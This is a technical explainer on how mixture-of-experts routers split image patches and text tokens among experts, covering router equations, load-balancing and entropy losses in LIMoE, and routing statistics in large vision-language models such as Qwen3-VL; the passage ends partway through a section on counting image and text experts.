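# How mixture-of-experts routers group image patches and text in vision and multimodal models

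## How a mixture-of-experts layer routes image patches and words

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of input. A learned component, the router, scores the experts for each piece and picks those with the highest scores. Adding experts gives the model more parameters, but the computation per input stays about the same because each input still passes through the same small number of experts. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the sparse layer from which current designs descend, with up to thousands of experts and only a few used for each input. Most large open models now use it. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google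 DeepMind, lists thirteen leading open-weight models as ranked by human raters in June 2026, and eleven of them are mixtures of experts.

Many mixture-of-experts models take images as well as text, and their routers sort the input into groups that nobody specified. Some experts receive mostly image patches and others mostly text. Among the image experts, some receive mostly patches from one region of the picture, of one texture or of one kind of object.

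### Turning pictures and text into tokens

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process a sequence of vectors called tokens. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into words and parts of words from a fixed vocabulary (262,000 entries in Gemma 4), and the model looks up a learned vector for each piece.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into small squares, called patches, because an image has no ready-made pieces like the words in a text. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 14-pixel patches becomes a 16 × 16 grid of 256. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The model arranges these numbers in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce a vector of the width used in the rest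 of the network (1,280 numbers in the paper's largest model).

That vector describes what is in the patch but not where the patch was. The transformer's attention treats its inputs as an unordered set, so without position information, a picture and a shuffled copy of it would look the same to the model. The model therefore adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each slot in the grid, to the patch vector. At the start of training, these embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the network has to learn that slot 17 lies directly under slot 1. Because the router receives the sum of content and position, it can sort patches by position as well as appearance.

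Large vision-language models usually pass the patches through a separate vision encoder first, and one image token in the language model then covers several patches. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 reduces an 896 × 896 image from 4,096 patches to 256 tokens. By then the encoder's attention layers have mixed information across the whole image, so a token for a patch of blank sky may also contain some information about the aeroplane beside it.

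Image and text tokens then enter the same network. *MoE-LLaVA* (2024), an early vision-language model with expert layers, joins them into one sequence. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, ran both through one shared encoder and gave it no explicit signal of each token's modality. If the router in such a model separates images from text, it does so using only the token vectors.

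### The expert layer

A transformer consists of a stack of blocks, and each block does two things to its tokens:

$$z' = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(z)) + z, \qquad z'' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(z')) + z'$$

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, or feed-forward part, is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The block adds the output of each step to that step's input through a residual connection.

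An expert layer replaces the MLP in a transformer block with several experts, each with the same form as that MLP but its own weights. Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) did this for images in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*. Their model, V-MoE, has 32 experts in each expert layer. All tokens share the rest of the block, including attention, so two tokens that are never sent to the same expert can still exchange information in every block. This limits how separate their processing can be.

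The router is a single learned matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. It multiplies the token vector $x$ to give one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. In the notation of Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*:

$$h(x) = W_r\,x, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x)}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

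Here $N$ is the number of experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest $p_i$. The layer saves computation by skipping all the other experts for this token.

In a toy example, the token is x = (2, −1), there are four experts, and k = 2. The rows of the router matrix are (1, 0), (0, −1), (0.5, 1) and (−1, −1).

| Expert | Score | Probability | Chosen |
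|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.644 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.237 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.087 | no |
| 4 | −1 | 0.032 | no |

Suppose expert 1 outputs (1, 0) for this token and expert 2 outputs (0, 2). The layer returns 0.644 × (1, 0) + 0.237 × (0, 2) = (0.644, 0.474). The residual connection adds this to the token, so the block outputs (2.644, −0.526) if we ignore the normalisation step.

Designs differ in how they turn scores into weights. Shazeer and colleagues kept the top k scores and then applied the softmax to only those, which would give weights of 0.731 and 0.269 in the example. That order fails when k = 1, because the softmax of a single score is always 1, so the router gets no training signal. Riquelme and colleagues therefore applied the softmax before selecting the top k. Some later models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert independently.

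Each score is a dot product, so an expert scores higher for tokens whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as its row. Training adjusts the rows through the weights $p_i$. If expert 1's output helped with this token, the update raises expert 1's probability for this token and similar ones. No term in the task loss directly rewards the router for separating images from words or skies from dogs.

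### Capacity and balance

Experts often sit on different chips, and the hardware works best with arrays of fixed size. Engineers therefore often set in advance how many tokens an expert can take. For V-MoE the limit is

$$B = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{k \cdot N_{\text{images}} \cdot P \cdot C}{E}\right)$$

where $P$ is now the number of tokens per image, $E$ the number of experts and $C$ a slack factor. Eight images of 256 tokens, with k = 2, 32 experts and C = 1.05, give each expert room for 134 tokens, slightly more than the 128 that a perfectly even split would send. When the router assigns more, the expert ignores the excess. A token that no chosen expert has room for is a dropped token: it skips the expert computation and moves on unchanged through the residual connection.

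The order in which tokens are assigned to experts determines which ones are left out when experts fill up. The standard method assigns tokens in sequence, so more experts are already full by the time it reaches patches late in an image's fixed order. Riquelme and colleagues instead ranked tokens from all the images in a batch by their highest routing weight and assigned the top-ranked tokens first. With that change, V-MoE stayed competitive with an ordinary model while its experts processed only 15 to 30% of the tokens. Evidently, a large share of image patches could skip expert computation with little harm to classification.

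Without a mechanism to balance the load, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues described a feedback loop in which an expert that happens to score well early receives more tokens, trains faster, becomes more useful and then scores even higher, while the other experts barely train. In the extreme case, one expert processes every token and the model is no more powerful than one without experts.

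The older of the two usual remedies is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that training minimises alongside the main task. The version of Fedus and colleagues, for k = 1, is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\,N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength (0.01 in their models). With four experts in perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4 and the loss equals α. If all tokens go to expert 1 with an average probability of 0.7, it equals 2.8α. The counts $f_i$ have no gradient, so the correction works through the probabilities, and it presses hardest on the busiest expert.

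Balancing the average routing weights does not ensure that every expert receives tokens. In an example from Riquelme and colleagues, the router assigns three experts weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for half the tokens, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the other half. Every expert's average weight is 0.5, but with k = 1 the second expert never receives a token. V-MoE therefore trains with one loss on the summed weights and another on an estimate of how many tokens each expert receives.

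An auxiliary loss also pulls the router away from the routing that would best serve the task. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced it with an adjustable bias for each expert. The model adds the bias to the expert's score when it picks the top k, but leaves it out when it weights the outputs. After each training batch, the bias falls by a small fixed step for every overloaded expert and rises by the same step for every underloaded one. In the toy example, a bias of 0.2 would lift expert 3 from 0.087 to 0.287, above expert 2 at 0.237. Expert 3 would then process the token, but its output would still have a weight of only 0.087. At the recommended step of 0.001, the bias would take 200 batches of underuse to reach 0.2.

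In a language model with 3 billion parameters, the bias cut the busiest expert's load from 52% above the average to 4% above it. It also slightly improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.97 to 7.92. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still presents both methods as the standard options. Neither takes account of modality, which affects how images and text divide among the experts. Mustafa and colleagues, for instance, had to add entropy losses that treat each modality separately.

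### Always-on experts, and routing whole images

Some models include experts that the router does not control. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) sends every token through a fixed set of them and reduces the number of routed experts per token to keep computation constant. The reasoning is that all tokens need some common knowledge, which several routed experts would otherwise each learn separately. Papers often call these fixed experts "shared experts", which can be confused with experts that the router often chooses for both images and text. Calling the first kind "always-on" and the second "dual-use" avoids this confusion.

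Three vision-language models come up repeatedly in recent work on the subject. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, give their layouts:

| Model | Expert layers | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Always-on part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 26 | 64 | 6 | two experts |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | one dense MLP |

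Qwen3-VL was trained with an auxiliary loss. Kimi-VL, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the learned bias and keeps it on after training. Kimi-VL and Gemma-4 also have always-on parts that process every image and text token. Their routing statistics omit this processing because they cover only the router's choices.

All three models route each token separately, as V-MoE does. The sky in a photograph can therefore go to one expert and the dog to another, and most images use most of the experts in a layer. In *Mobile V-MoEs*, Daxberger, Weers and colleagues (2023) routed whole images instead, because loading many experts for one picture is too demanding for a phone. They trained the router to recognise ten broad classes, such as dogs, birds or food, with one expert for each. On the ImageNet classification test, with two experts per image, this small model scored 74.4%, compared with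 71.7% for an ordinary network using the same amount of computation and 74.9% for learned routing of single patches. Patch routing used up to 11.05 million parameters per image, while whole-image routing used 6.31 million.

Grouping the classes at random reduced accuracy to 69.2%, below that of the ordinary network. So a sensible grouping helped there, though some of the loss may come from images sent to the wrong expert, because random groups are also harder for a router to recognise. Groups based on position or texture within a picture can appear only when the model routes each patch separately rather than the whole image.

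### Measuring who goes where

Ge and colleagues measure how a layer treats the two modalities by counting how often its router selects each expert for image tokens and for text tokens. An expert's image load is its share of the layer's selections for image tokens, and its text load is its share of the selections for text tokens. If the router selected all experts equally often for both modalities in a layer of 128 experts, every expert's image load and text load would be 1/128.

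The share of text among the tokens an expert receives can misrepresent its preference when a dataset has far more image tokens than text tokens. In the image-and-question set that Ge and colleagues fed to Qwen3-VL, image tokens outnumber text tokens 18 to 1. Suppose a sample contains 1,800 image tokens and 100 text tokens, and the router sends each token to eight of the 128 experts. An expert with no preference receives about 112.5 image tokens and 6.25 text tokens. Because text makes up only 1/19 of that total, about 5%, the expert looks like an image expert.

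The balanced text share removes the effect of the numbers:

$$\text{balanced text share} = \frac{\text{text load}}{\text{text load} + \text{image load}}$$

For the expert without a preference, this is (1/128) / (2/128), or 50%. In Qwen3-VL, 60% of all experts have a raw text share below 5%. But at an image-to-text ratio of 18 to 1, a raw share of 5% corresponds to a balanced share of about 49%, so even experts that only slightly favour images fall below the cut-off.

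*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) samples 3,840 image patches and the same number of text tokens, so the raw share and the balanced share are equal. Both shares still depend on which images and texts are in the sample.

Two further quantities describe a whole layer at once. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads:

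$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0 bits when one expert receives everything and 2 bits when four experts share equally. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of experts. For the toy token above, with probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, the entropy is about 1.37 bits, or about 2.6 effective experts. Entropy computed for each token can differ from entropy computed on the average over many tokens, because a router can give all of each token's probability to one expert and still spread the tokens evenly across experts.

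The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, here the image loads $P$ and the text loads $Q$ of a layer:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

The measure is 0 when images and text use the experts in identical proportions and 1 bit when they have no expert in common. If image tokens divide equally between experts 1 and 2, and text tokens equally between experts 2 and 3, the value is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. Ge and colleagues measured 0.2 to 0.5 bits in every layer of their three models, so images and text use the experts in different proportions but still share some of them.

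### What a routing record leaves open

Anyone running an open model can easily collect routing statistics by logging the router's choices for every token. These statistics show where tokens go, but they don't show what the experts do with them or whether the model needs the experts to do it.

Two experts could receive entirely different tokens and compute nearly the same function. Riquelme and colleagues raised this possibility for V-MoE in 2021, noting that a router over near-identical experts would do little more than divide the work among them. Conversely, a single expert that serves both modalities could handle image tokens with one part of its weights and text tokens with another. The load figures also count a selection with a weight of 0.237 the same as one with a weight of 0.644, and they don't measure how much the expert's output changes the token, which the residual connection carries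 forward anyway.

Ge and colleagues compare the routing record to a brain scan. A brain region that is active during a task may not be necessary for it, so neurologists test this by studying patients with damage to that region. The equivalent test for an expert is to remove it and measure what the model can no longer do. Judging how far separate routing is evidence of separate processing requires such experiments and direct comparisons of what the experts compute.

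## How image experts and text experts arose in LIMoE

In 2022, Mustafa and colleagues at Google Brain trained LIMoE, the first large mixture-of-experts model to take both images and text. Its router received no labels distinguishing images from text, yet some experts came to process mostly image patches and others mostly text.

LIMoE matches pictures to captions. Earlier models for this task, such as OpenAI's CLIP, use separate networks, or towers, for images and text. A single shared network could extend more easily to other modalities, but ordinary shared networks are less accurate. At one model size, one classified 49.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 54.7% for two towers. In *LIMoE*, a blog post about the work, Mustafa and Riquelme (2022) suggest that the two modalities interfere with each other or that the shared network lacks capacity. Experts could help with both problems,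 because they add parameters and let images and text use different ones. LIMoE scored 56.9% with about half the compute of the two towers.

These are zero-shot scores, meaning the model had no extra training for the test. It encodes the picture and a caption for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "a photo of a flamingo", then picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's.

### One encoder, separate passes

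In LIMoE, image patches and pieces of words enter through different input layers but share every transformer block after that. A picture and its caption are processed separately. At the end, the model averages the token vectors of each into a single vector and multiplies it by a small matrix, using one matrix for images and another for text.

Image and text tokens therefore never attend to each other, so no information passes between them. They do share the network's weights and the limited capacity of its experts, so an image patch can displace a text token from an expert. In the large vision-language models, by contrast, attention mixes image and text tokens in every block.

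Training compares the final vectors. For a batch of $n$ pairs, with $z_{i_j}$ the vector of picture $j$, $z_{t_j}$ the vector of its caption and $T$ a learned scale, the contrastive loss for pair $j$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_j = -\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{e^{\langle z_{i_j},\,z_{t_j}\rangle/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\langle z_{i_j},\,z_{t_k}\rangle/T}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{e^{\langle z_{i_j},\,z_{t_j}\rangle/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\langle z_{i_k},\,z_{t_j}\rangle/T}}$$

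The first term is small when the picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and the second is small when the caption is closer to its own picture than to the other pictures. Suppose a batch has two pairs, and the scaled similarity is 2 for matching items and 0 for mismatched ones. Both fractions are then e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If all four similarities were equal, the fractions would drop to 0.5 and the loss would rise to 0.69. No term in this loss specifies which expert should process which input.

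Most of the detailed experiments use B/16, a base-size transformer with 16-pixel patches. It has 12 blocks. Every second block contains 32 experts, and each token uses one of them. An image gives 196 tokens. A caption has 16 slots, and padding tokens fill any unused slots. The largest model, H/14, has 32 blocks, 12 of them with expert layers of 32 experts each. It has 5.6 billion parameters, uses 675 million of them for each token, and reached 84.1% on ImageNet.

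The router received no labels marking which tokens were text, but it could probably distinguish them from image patches easily. The two input layers can place patches and words in different regions of the vector space, and a router that uses dot products can readily separate two such regions.

### A balanced router that drops the text

Mustafa and colleagues began with the balancing losses of V-MoE and found that a router can satisfy them even when the experts process almost none of the text. For example, an image-text pair might have 196 patches and 16 text tokens. An even split of these 212 tokens over 32 experts would give each expert 6.6. If the router instead spreads only the patches evenly, 6.1 to each expert, and sends all 16 text tokens to one expert, that expert receives 22.1 tokens per pair but has room for only about 6.6, plus any slack. If the router assigns the patches first,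 room remains for about half a text token per pair, and the rest skip the expert. The skipped tokens still pass through attention and through the ordinary MLPs in the other blocks, so the model can encode captions, but with much less computation.

One of the V-MoE losses, the importance loss, barely registers this failure. It sums the routing weights that each expert receives over the batch and compares the spread of the sums with their mean:

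$$L_{\text{imp}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the sums}}{\text{mean of the sums}}\right)^2$$

If the router gives nearly all of each token's weight to one expert, the sums in the example are 22.1 for the text expert and 6.1 for each of the others, and the loss is 0.18. Sending every token, images included, to a single expert would give a loss of 31. Losing the text therefore raises the loss by about 0.6% of the gap between perfect balance and total collapse. Mustafa and colleagues similarly say that this model's router can bring the importance loss to within 0.5% of its minimum by balancing the image tokens perfectly and dropping all the text.

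If text makes up a fraction $t$ of all tokens and goes to one of $E$ experts, while the patches spread evenly, the loss is $(E-1)\,t^2$. Because $t$ is squared, the loss is very small when text is a small minority of the tokens. The experiments had 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens. At 3 to 1, sending all the text to one expert raises the loss by 6% of its range, and at 17 to 1 by only 0.3%.

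Real training runs with these losses were less orderly than the example. Text experts did form, but the router kept changing which experts it sent text to. Many text tokens were not processed by any expert, and training became unstable.

Pooling the two modalities in one balancing loss still hides uneven expert loads in newer models. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, trained vision-language models in which image tokens overloaded some experts and text tokens overloaded others. These imbalances cancelled out when the mix of image and text tokens was close to that used in training, but became visible when the researchers changed the image resolution.

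### The two entropy losses

The remedy in LIMoE was to measure routing for each modality separately. For modality $m$ with $n_m$ tokens in the batch, let $p(\cdot \mid x_i)$ be the router's probabilities for token $x_i$, and let $\bar{p}_m$ be the average of these probabilities over all tokens of that modality. The two new losses are

$$\Omega_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \Omega_{\text{global}} = -H(\bar{p}_m)$$

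Here $H$ is entropy with natural logarithms, so the effective number of experts is $e^H$. Minimising the local loss concentrates each token's routing probabilities on few experts. Minimising the global loss raises the entropy of the average routing distribution, which spreads that modality's tokens over several experts.

With only the local loss added, the router's assignments stopped shifting, but in one layer it sent all the text to a single expert, which caused even more text to be dropped. Adding the global loss corrected this, and the experts then processed nearly all image and text tokens.

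Minimising the two losses together maximises the mutual information between experts and tokens within each modality. Mutual information measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the expert, and here it equals the entropy of the average routing distribution minus the average entropy of each token's distribution.

Mustafa and colleagues wanted text to use several experts but not necessarily all of them, so they put a threshold $\tau$ on the global loss:

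$$\Omega^{\tau}_{\text{global}} = \max\{0,\; \tau - H(\bar{p}_m)\}$$

Once the entropy of the average reaches $\tau$, the loss is zero and has no further effect. Setting $\tau = \log S$ requires an effective number of at least $S$ experts. With $\tau = \log 4 = 1.386$, four ways of routing text give these values:

| Routing of the text tokens | Local loss | Entropy of the average | Thresholded global loss | Mutual information |
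|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token certain, split evenly over four experts | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Each token certain, all on one expert | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Each token gives 1/4 to each of four experts | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Each token certain, split 40/30/10/10/10% over five | 0 | 1.418 | 0 | 1.418 |

The second row shows the collapse that the local loss does not penalise. In the third row, the average looks balanced, but the router gives every token the same probabilities, which only the local loss penalises. The last row satisfies both losses with an uneven split, because an unequal split among five experts can have as much entropy as an equal split among four.

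None of these losses penalizes an expert for processing both images and text. The four text experts in the first row could also process thousands of patches without increasing any of them. Mustafa and colleagues also tried a loss that directly rewards separation, using the mutual information between experts and modalities. For two modalities, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the average routing of images and that of text, so training with it pushes the two averages apart. Zero-shot performance with this loss was 1.5% worse than with the standard LIMoE losses.

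LIMoE applies the local loss only to text, a choice based on a search over more than 100 combinations of losses. The best model with the local loss on text reached a zero-shot accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 53.3% for the best model without it. Applying the local loss to images lowered the best accuracy from 56.2% to 53.5%. The global loss on images made almost no difference, since images spread over many experts anyway.

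The local loss suits a model that uses one expert per token, because it rewards giving all the probability to a single expert. For larger $k$, the researchers changed the loss to reward placing the probability anywhere within the top $k$ experts, and changed the order in which tokens get their places to match the new loss. After these changes, zero-shot accuracy rose from 55.5% with one expert per token to 61.0% with five. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes a recent method, CoPRIME, that also uses an entropy term, in its case to counter the bias from unequal token counts.

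### Which tokens get a place

Even a well-trained router sometimes overfills an expert. V-MoE's ranking of tokens by routing weight, which Riquelme and colleagues called batch priority routing, served mainly to save computation in finished models. In LIMoE it became essential for training. The order in which tokens received their places changed the B/16 model's accuracy enormously:

| Order of assignment | Zero-shot accuracy |
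|---|---|
| Text first | 0.1% |
| Images first | 17.8% |
| Random | 37.6% |
| Highest routing weight first | 56.9% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy, so putting text first did not protect the text. That run also had a lower text threshold than the others, log 4 instead of log 9, and some runs at log 4 were erratic even with priority routing. The lower threshold may therefore have contributed to the result, but no other run at log 4 with one expert per token and priority routing came near 0.1%.

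Priority routing and the local loss reinforce each other. The local loss raises the highest routing weight of text tokens, and priority routing assigns tokens with high weights to experts first. Mustafa and colleagues checked whether this simply put all text first. They found that text usually ranked ahead, but some image patches ranked above some text tokens, especially in later layers.

Training also depended on how many tokens were routed together. Routing a device's 128 image-caption pairs as one group gave 56.7% accuracy. Splitting them into four groups, each with its own balancing and capacity limits, reduced accuracy only slightly and cut time per training step by 30%. Eight groups reduced accuracy to 47.4% and 32 groups to 23.8%. With one pair per group, the model did no better than guessing. Small groups contain similar tokens, which are hard to spread over many experts, and give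 unreliable averages for the balancing losses. Image-only models worked with much smaller groups of about 400 tokens, compared with 6,784 in each of LIMoE's four groups.

### How much the entropy losses helped

The failure analysis suggests that the old losses should work once images and text have equal numbers of tokens. If half of all tokens are text and they all go to one expert, the importance loss rises to 25% of its range, which should be hard for training to ignore. Mustafa and colleagues tested this by changing the patch size, which changes the number of image tokens while the caption length stays at 16:

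| Image tokens | Image tokens per text token | Zero-shot accuracy, V-MoE losses only | Zero-shot accuracy, with entropy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.6 | 24.8% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 1 | 26.8% | 40.7% |
| 49 | 3.1 | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| 81 | 5.1 | 28.9% | 54.1% |
| 196 | 12.2 | 17.5% | 57.2% |
| 324 | 20.2 | 40.8% | 58.1% |

The entropy losses helped at every ratio of image to text tokens. They added 13.9 points even when the counts were equal, so unequal counts cannot be the only cause of the problem. With 196 image tokens, they added 39.7 points. At that setting, the model with only the V-MoE losses scored far below the ordinary shared network's 49.8%, so adding experts without suitable losses lowered the score.

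With the V-MoE losses, accuracy falls to 17.5% at 196 image tokens and then rises to 40.8% at 324. Training with these losses was unstable, so any single figure may partly reflect chance, and the direction of each gap is more reliable than its exact size. The researchers write that they do not fully understand how the two modalities interfere in routing.

With the entropy losses, LIMoE beat ordinary shared networks that used the same amount of compute at every size in the study. It raised zero-shot accuracy from 44.4% to 57.9% in the smallest model and from 73.5% to 78.6% in the largest model of the controlled comparison. Increasing the number of experts in B/16 from four to 64 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 58.0%. When trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset, LIMoE reached 61.0%, compared with 56.0% for the ordinary network.

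### The threshold sets the number of text experts

To test whether the number of text experts reflects something about language or only the setting of $\tau$, Mustafa and colleagues trained B/16 models with eight text thresholds, each combined with seven image thresholds. They measured the number of text experts by how many experts were needed to cover 90% of the text tokens.

| Effective minimum S for text | Experts covering 90% of text | Zero-shot accuracy across the seven image settings |
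|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 53.8–54.4% |
| 2.5 | 2–3 | 16.7–53.5% |
| 4 | 4–5 | 21.9–55.7% |
| 6.5 | 7 | 55.0–56.6% |
| 9 | 9 | 56.1–57.0% |
| 12 | 12 | 56.6–57.7% |
| 24 | 23 | 57.1–58.3% |
| 32 | 25–26 | 56.9–57.5% |

The number of text experts follows the setting closely until it nears the total of 32, but images need 27 to 29 experts for 90% coverage at every setting. The image threshold had no systematic effect on accuracy.

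With S = 1, the global loss is switched off and the text settles on one or two experts. These models still score about 54%, roughly three points below the better settings, although the failure analysis implies they should do much worse. They still have the local loss and priority routing, which keep text on stable experts and give it a good chance of a place there. So concentrating text on very few experts is not enough by itself to make the model fail. The severe failures came at S = 2.5 and S = 4, where some runs trained normally and others fell as low as 17%. The paper does not explain why the failures occur at these intermediate values.

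Above S = 6.5, accuracy hardly depends on the number of text experts. A model with seven does about as well as one with 25. The researchers could not explain why. They also could not say whether text is routed differently from images because there is less of it in the training data or because the two differ in some deeper way.

### What the experts processed

To see how individual experts divided the work, Mustafa and colleagues examined H/14 and two small models, B/16 and B/32, which each have eight experts per layer. In both small models, most experts handled both images and text on the training data. This was nearly inevitable for B/16, because its threshold required text to use the equivalent of six of the eight experts. B/32, which has larger patches and only 49 image tokens per picture, had a threshold of three, yet most of its experts still handled both.

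How the experts divided images and text depended on the data. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that the models had not trained on, the loads became uneven, the experts dropped many more tokens, and in some layers of B/32 one expert processed only text. The same expert can therefore appear to handle both images and text on one dataset but only text on another.

In H/14, which had about 27 image tokens for every text token, three or four of the 32 experts in a layer handled the text. That agrees with the model's threshold of log 4. Text makes up only 1/28 of the tokens, about enough to fill one expert at an even load, so three or four text experts would have room left for patches. Mustafa and Riquelme observe that nearly all experts in LIMoE process at least some images, while some process mostly images, some mostly text and some both. Some image experts in H/14 favoured recognisable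 kinds of patches, such as eyes or wheels.

Because the experts specialised, the models handled single-modality batches poorly. Zero-shot testing produces such batches because it encodes all the captions first and then all the pictures. A batch of captions fills the text experts and leaves most others idle, so under normal capacity limits the model would drop many tokens. The researchers avoided this in testing by giving every expert 16 times the capacity that an even split would require. They also found that they could remove most experts for text-only input with little loss.

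They also traced tokens from one expert layer to the next in the two small models. For image tokens, the first two or three expert layers were heavily interconnected, so knowing a patch's expert in one layer did little to help predict its expert in the next. Text tokens followed more predictable paths. This may just be because there were few text experts, which makes a path easier to guess. It does not show that text tokens follow dedicated circuits through the network.

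The router also gave its top expert a higher probability for text than for images. In H/14, this top probability rose from layer to layer for image tokens, although no loss required it to be high. For text tokens, it was close to 1 in nearly every case, as the local loss requires.

### Sorting text by part of speech

The few text experts in H/14 divided the text partly by grammar. Mustafa and colleagues used a standard language-processing toolkit to label tokens as nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions or determiners, then counted how many of each type went to each text expert in three layers. One expert in layer 14 received mainly nouns and adjectives, with some padding, but no verbs, prepositions or determiners. Other experts received mostly padding, and two experts in layers 6 and 31 received some tokens of every type.

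The researchers call this analysis preliminary. The tokenizer splits some words into pieces that can go to different experts, which makes exact labelling impossible. The captions may also have contributed to the pattern, because a quarter of the images in each H/14 training batch came from a classification dataset and had only lists of class names as captions. These lists are mostly nouns, so an expert that received many of them would appear to specialise in nouns even if it was responding to the style of caption. Some experts also mainly process padding, so an expert with a high text load may not do much with language.

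### How far the split was spontaneous

Mustafa and colleagues say the modality-specific experts emerged organically, and in one respect the evidence supports this well. No loss in the standard LIMoE recipe rewards an expert for taking only one modality, and specialised experts also appeared with the original V-MoE losses, which do not distinguish between images and text. The entropy losses made the split stable but were not necessary for it.

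The router never received modality labels as input, but training used them because the entropy losses compute separate averages for images and text. The losses also determined how confidently the router assigned text and, through the threshold, how many experts text used. The three or four text experts in H/14 are therefore weak evidence about how many experts language needs.

How the experts are initialised may matter too. LIMoE trained from random weights, so its experts differed from the beginning. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) notes that training expert models from scratch can be prohibitively expensive, and that it is cheaper to build the experts by copying the MLPs of an ordinary trained model. These identical copies tend to specialise less, so the split that arose spontaneously in LIMoE may be weaker in models built this way.

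The threshold experiments also suggest that LIMoE did not need the split, since it classified images just as well when most of its experts served both images and text. At S = 4, four or five experts cover 90% of the text and about 27 cover 90% of the images, so the two groups could be almost entirely separate. At S = 24, the numbers are 23 and 29, so at least 20 of the layer's 32 experts must belong to both groups. Models at this setting scored between 57.1% and 58.3%, which overlaps with the range of 56.6% to 57.7% at S = 12 and is higher than the results at every lower setting.

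## How image and text tokens divide among experts in large vision-language models

LIMoE processed an image and its caption separately and compared them only at the end. Later large vision-language models generate text from images. They put the image and question tokens in one sequence, which a language model continues one token at a time.

In a language model, later tokens attend to earlier ones, so when the image comes before the question, the question tokens can collect information from the image patches at every block. By the later layers, the token for "colour" may carry the colour of the car in the picture. It is still recorded as text, because routing records label tokens by how they entered the sequence. An expert with a high text load may therefore process a good deal of visual information.

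Image tokens also get a less direct training signal than in LIMoE, where every patch contributed directly to the vector that the loss compared with the caption. A vision-language model usually predicts nothing at image positions. *MoTE* (2025), which adds experts to a small vision-language model, computes the prediction loss only on the words of the answer. An expert's change to an image token affects that loss only if a later text token attends to the result. The balancing loss, however, counts image tokens the same way as text tokens.

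Most of the evidence on large models comes from Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, which each have 128 routed experts per layer, and Kimi-VL, which has 64. Qwen3-VL balances load across experts with an auxiliary loss and Kimi-VL with a learned bias, but Ge and colleagues name no balancing method for Gemma-4. An image becomes at most 1,280 tokens in Qwen3-VL, 1,024 in Kimi-VL and 280 in Gemma-4.

### Counting image experts and text experts

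In October 2026, Marsili and colleagues logged which experts Qwen3-VL's router selected for equal samples of image patches and text tokens. Each expert was selected an average of 240 times per modality. The researchers grouped all 6,144 experts by the percentage of their selections that came from text. The histogram had one peak at 0–5% text, with 462 experts, and another at 60–65%, with 433. Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001).

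Both peaks are modest. If the experts were spread evenly over twenty such bins, each bin would hold 307, and both peaks are about one and a half times that high. The test statistic of 0.0136 means the cumulative distribution lies within 1.4 percentage points of the nearest single-peaked one. The test can detect a departure that small because there are thousands of experts.

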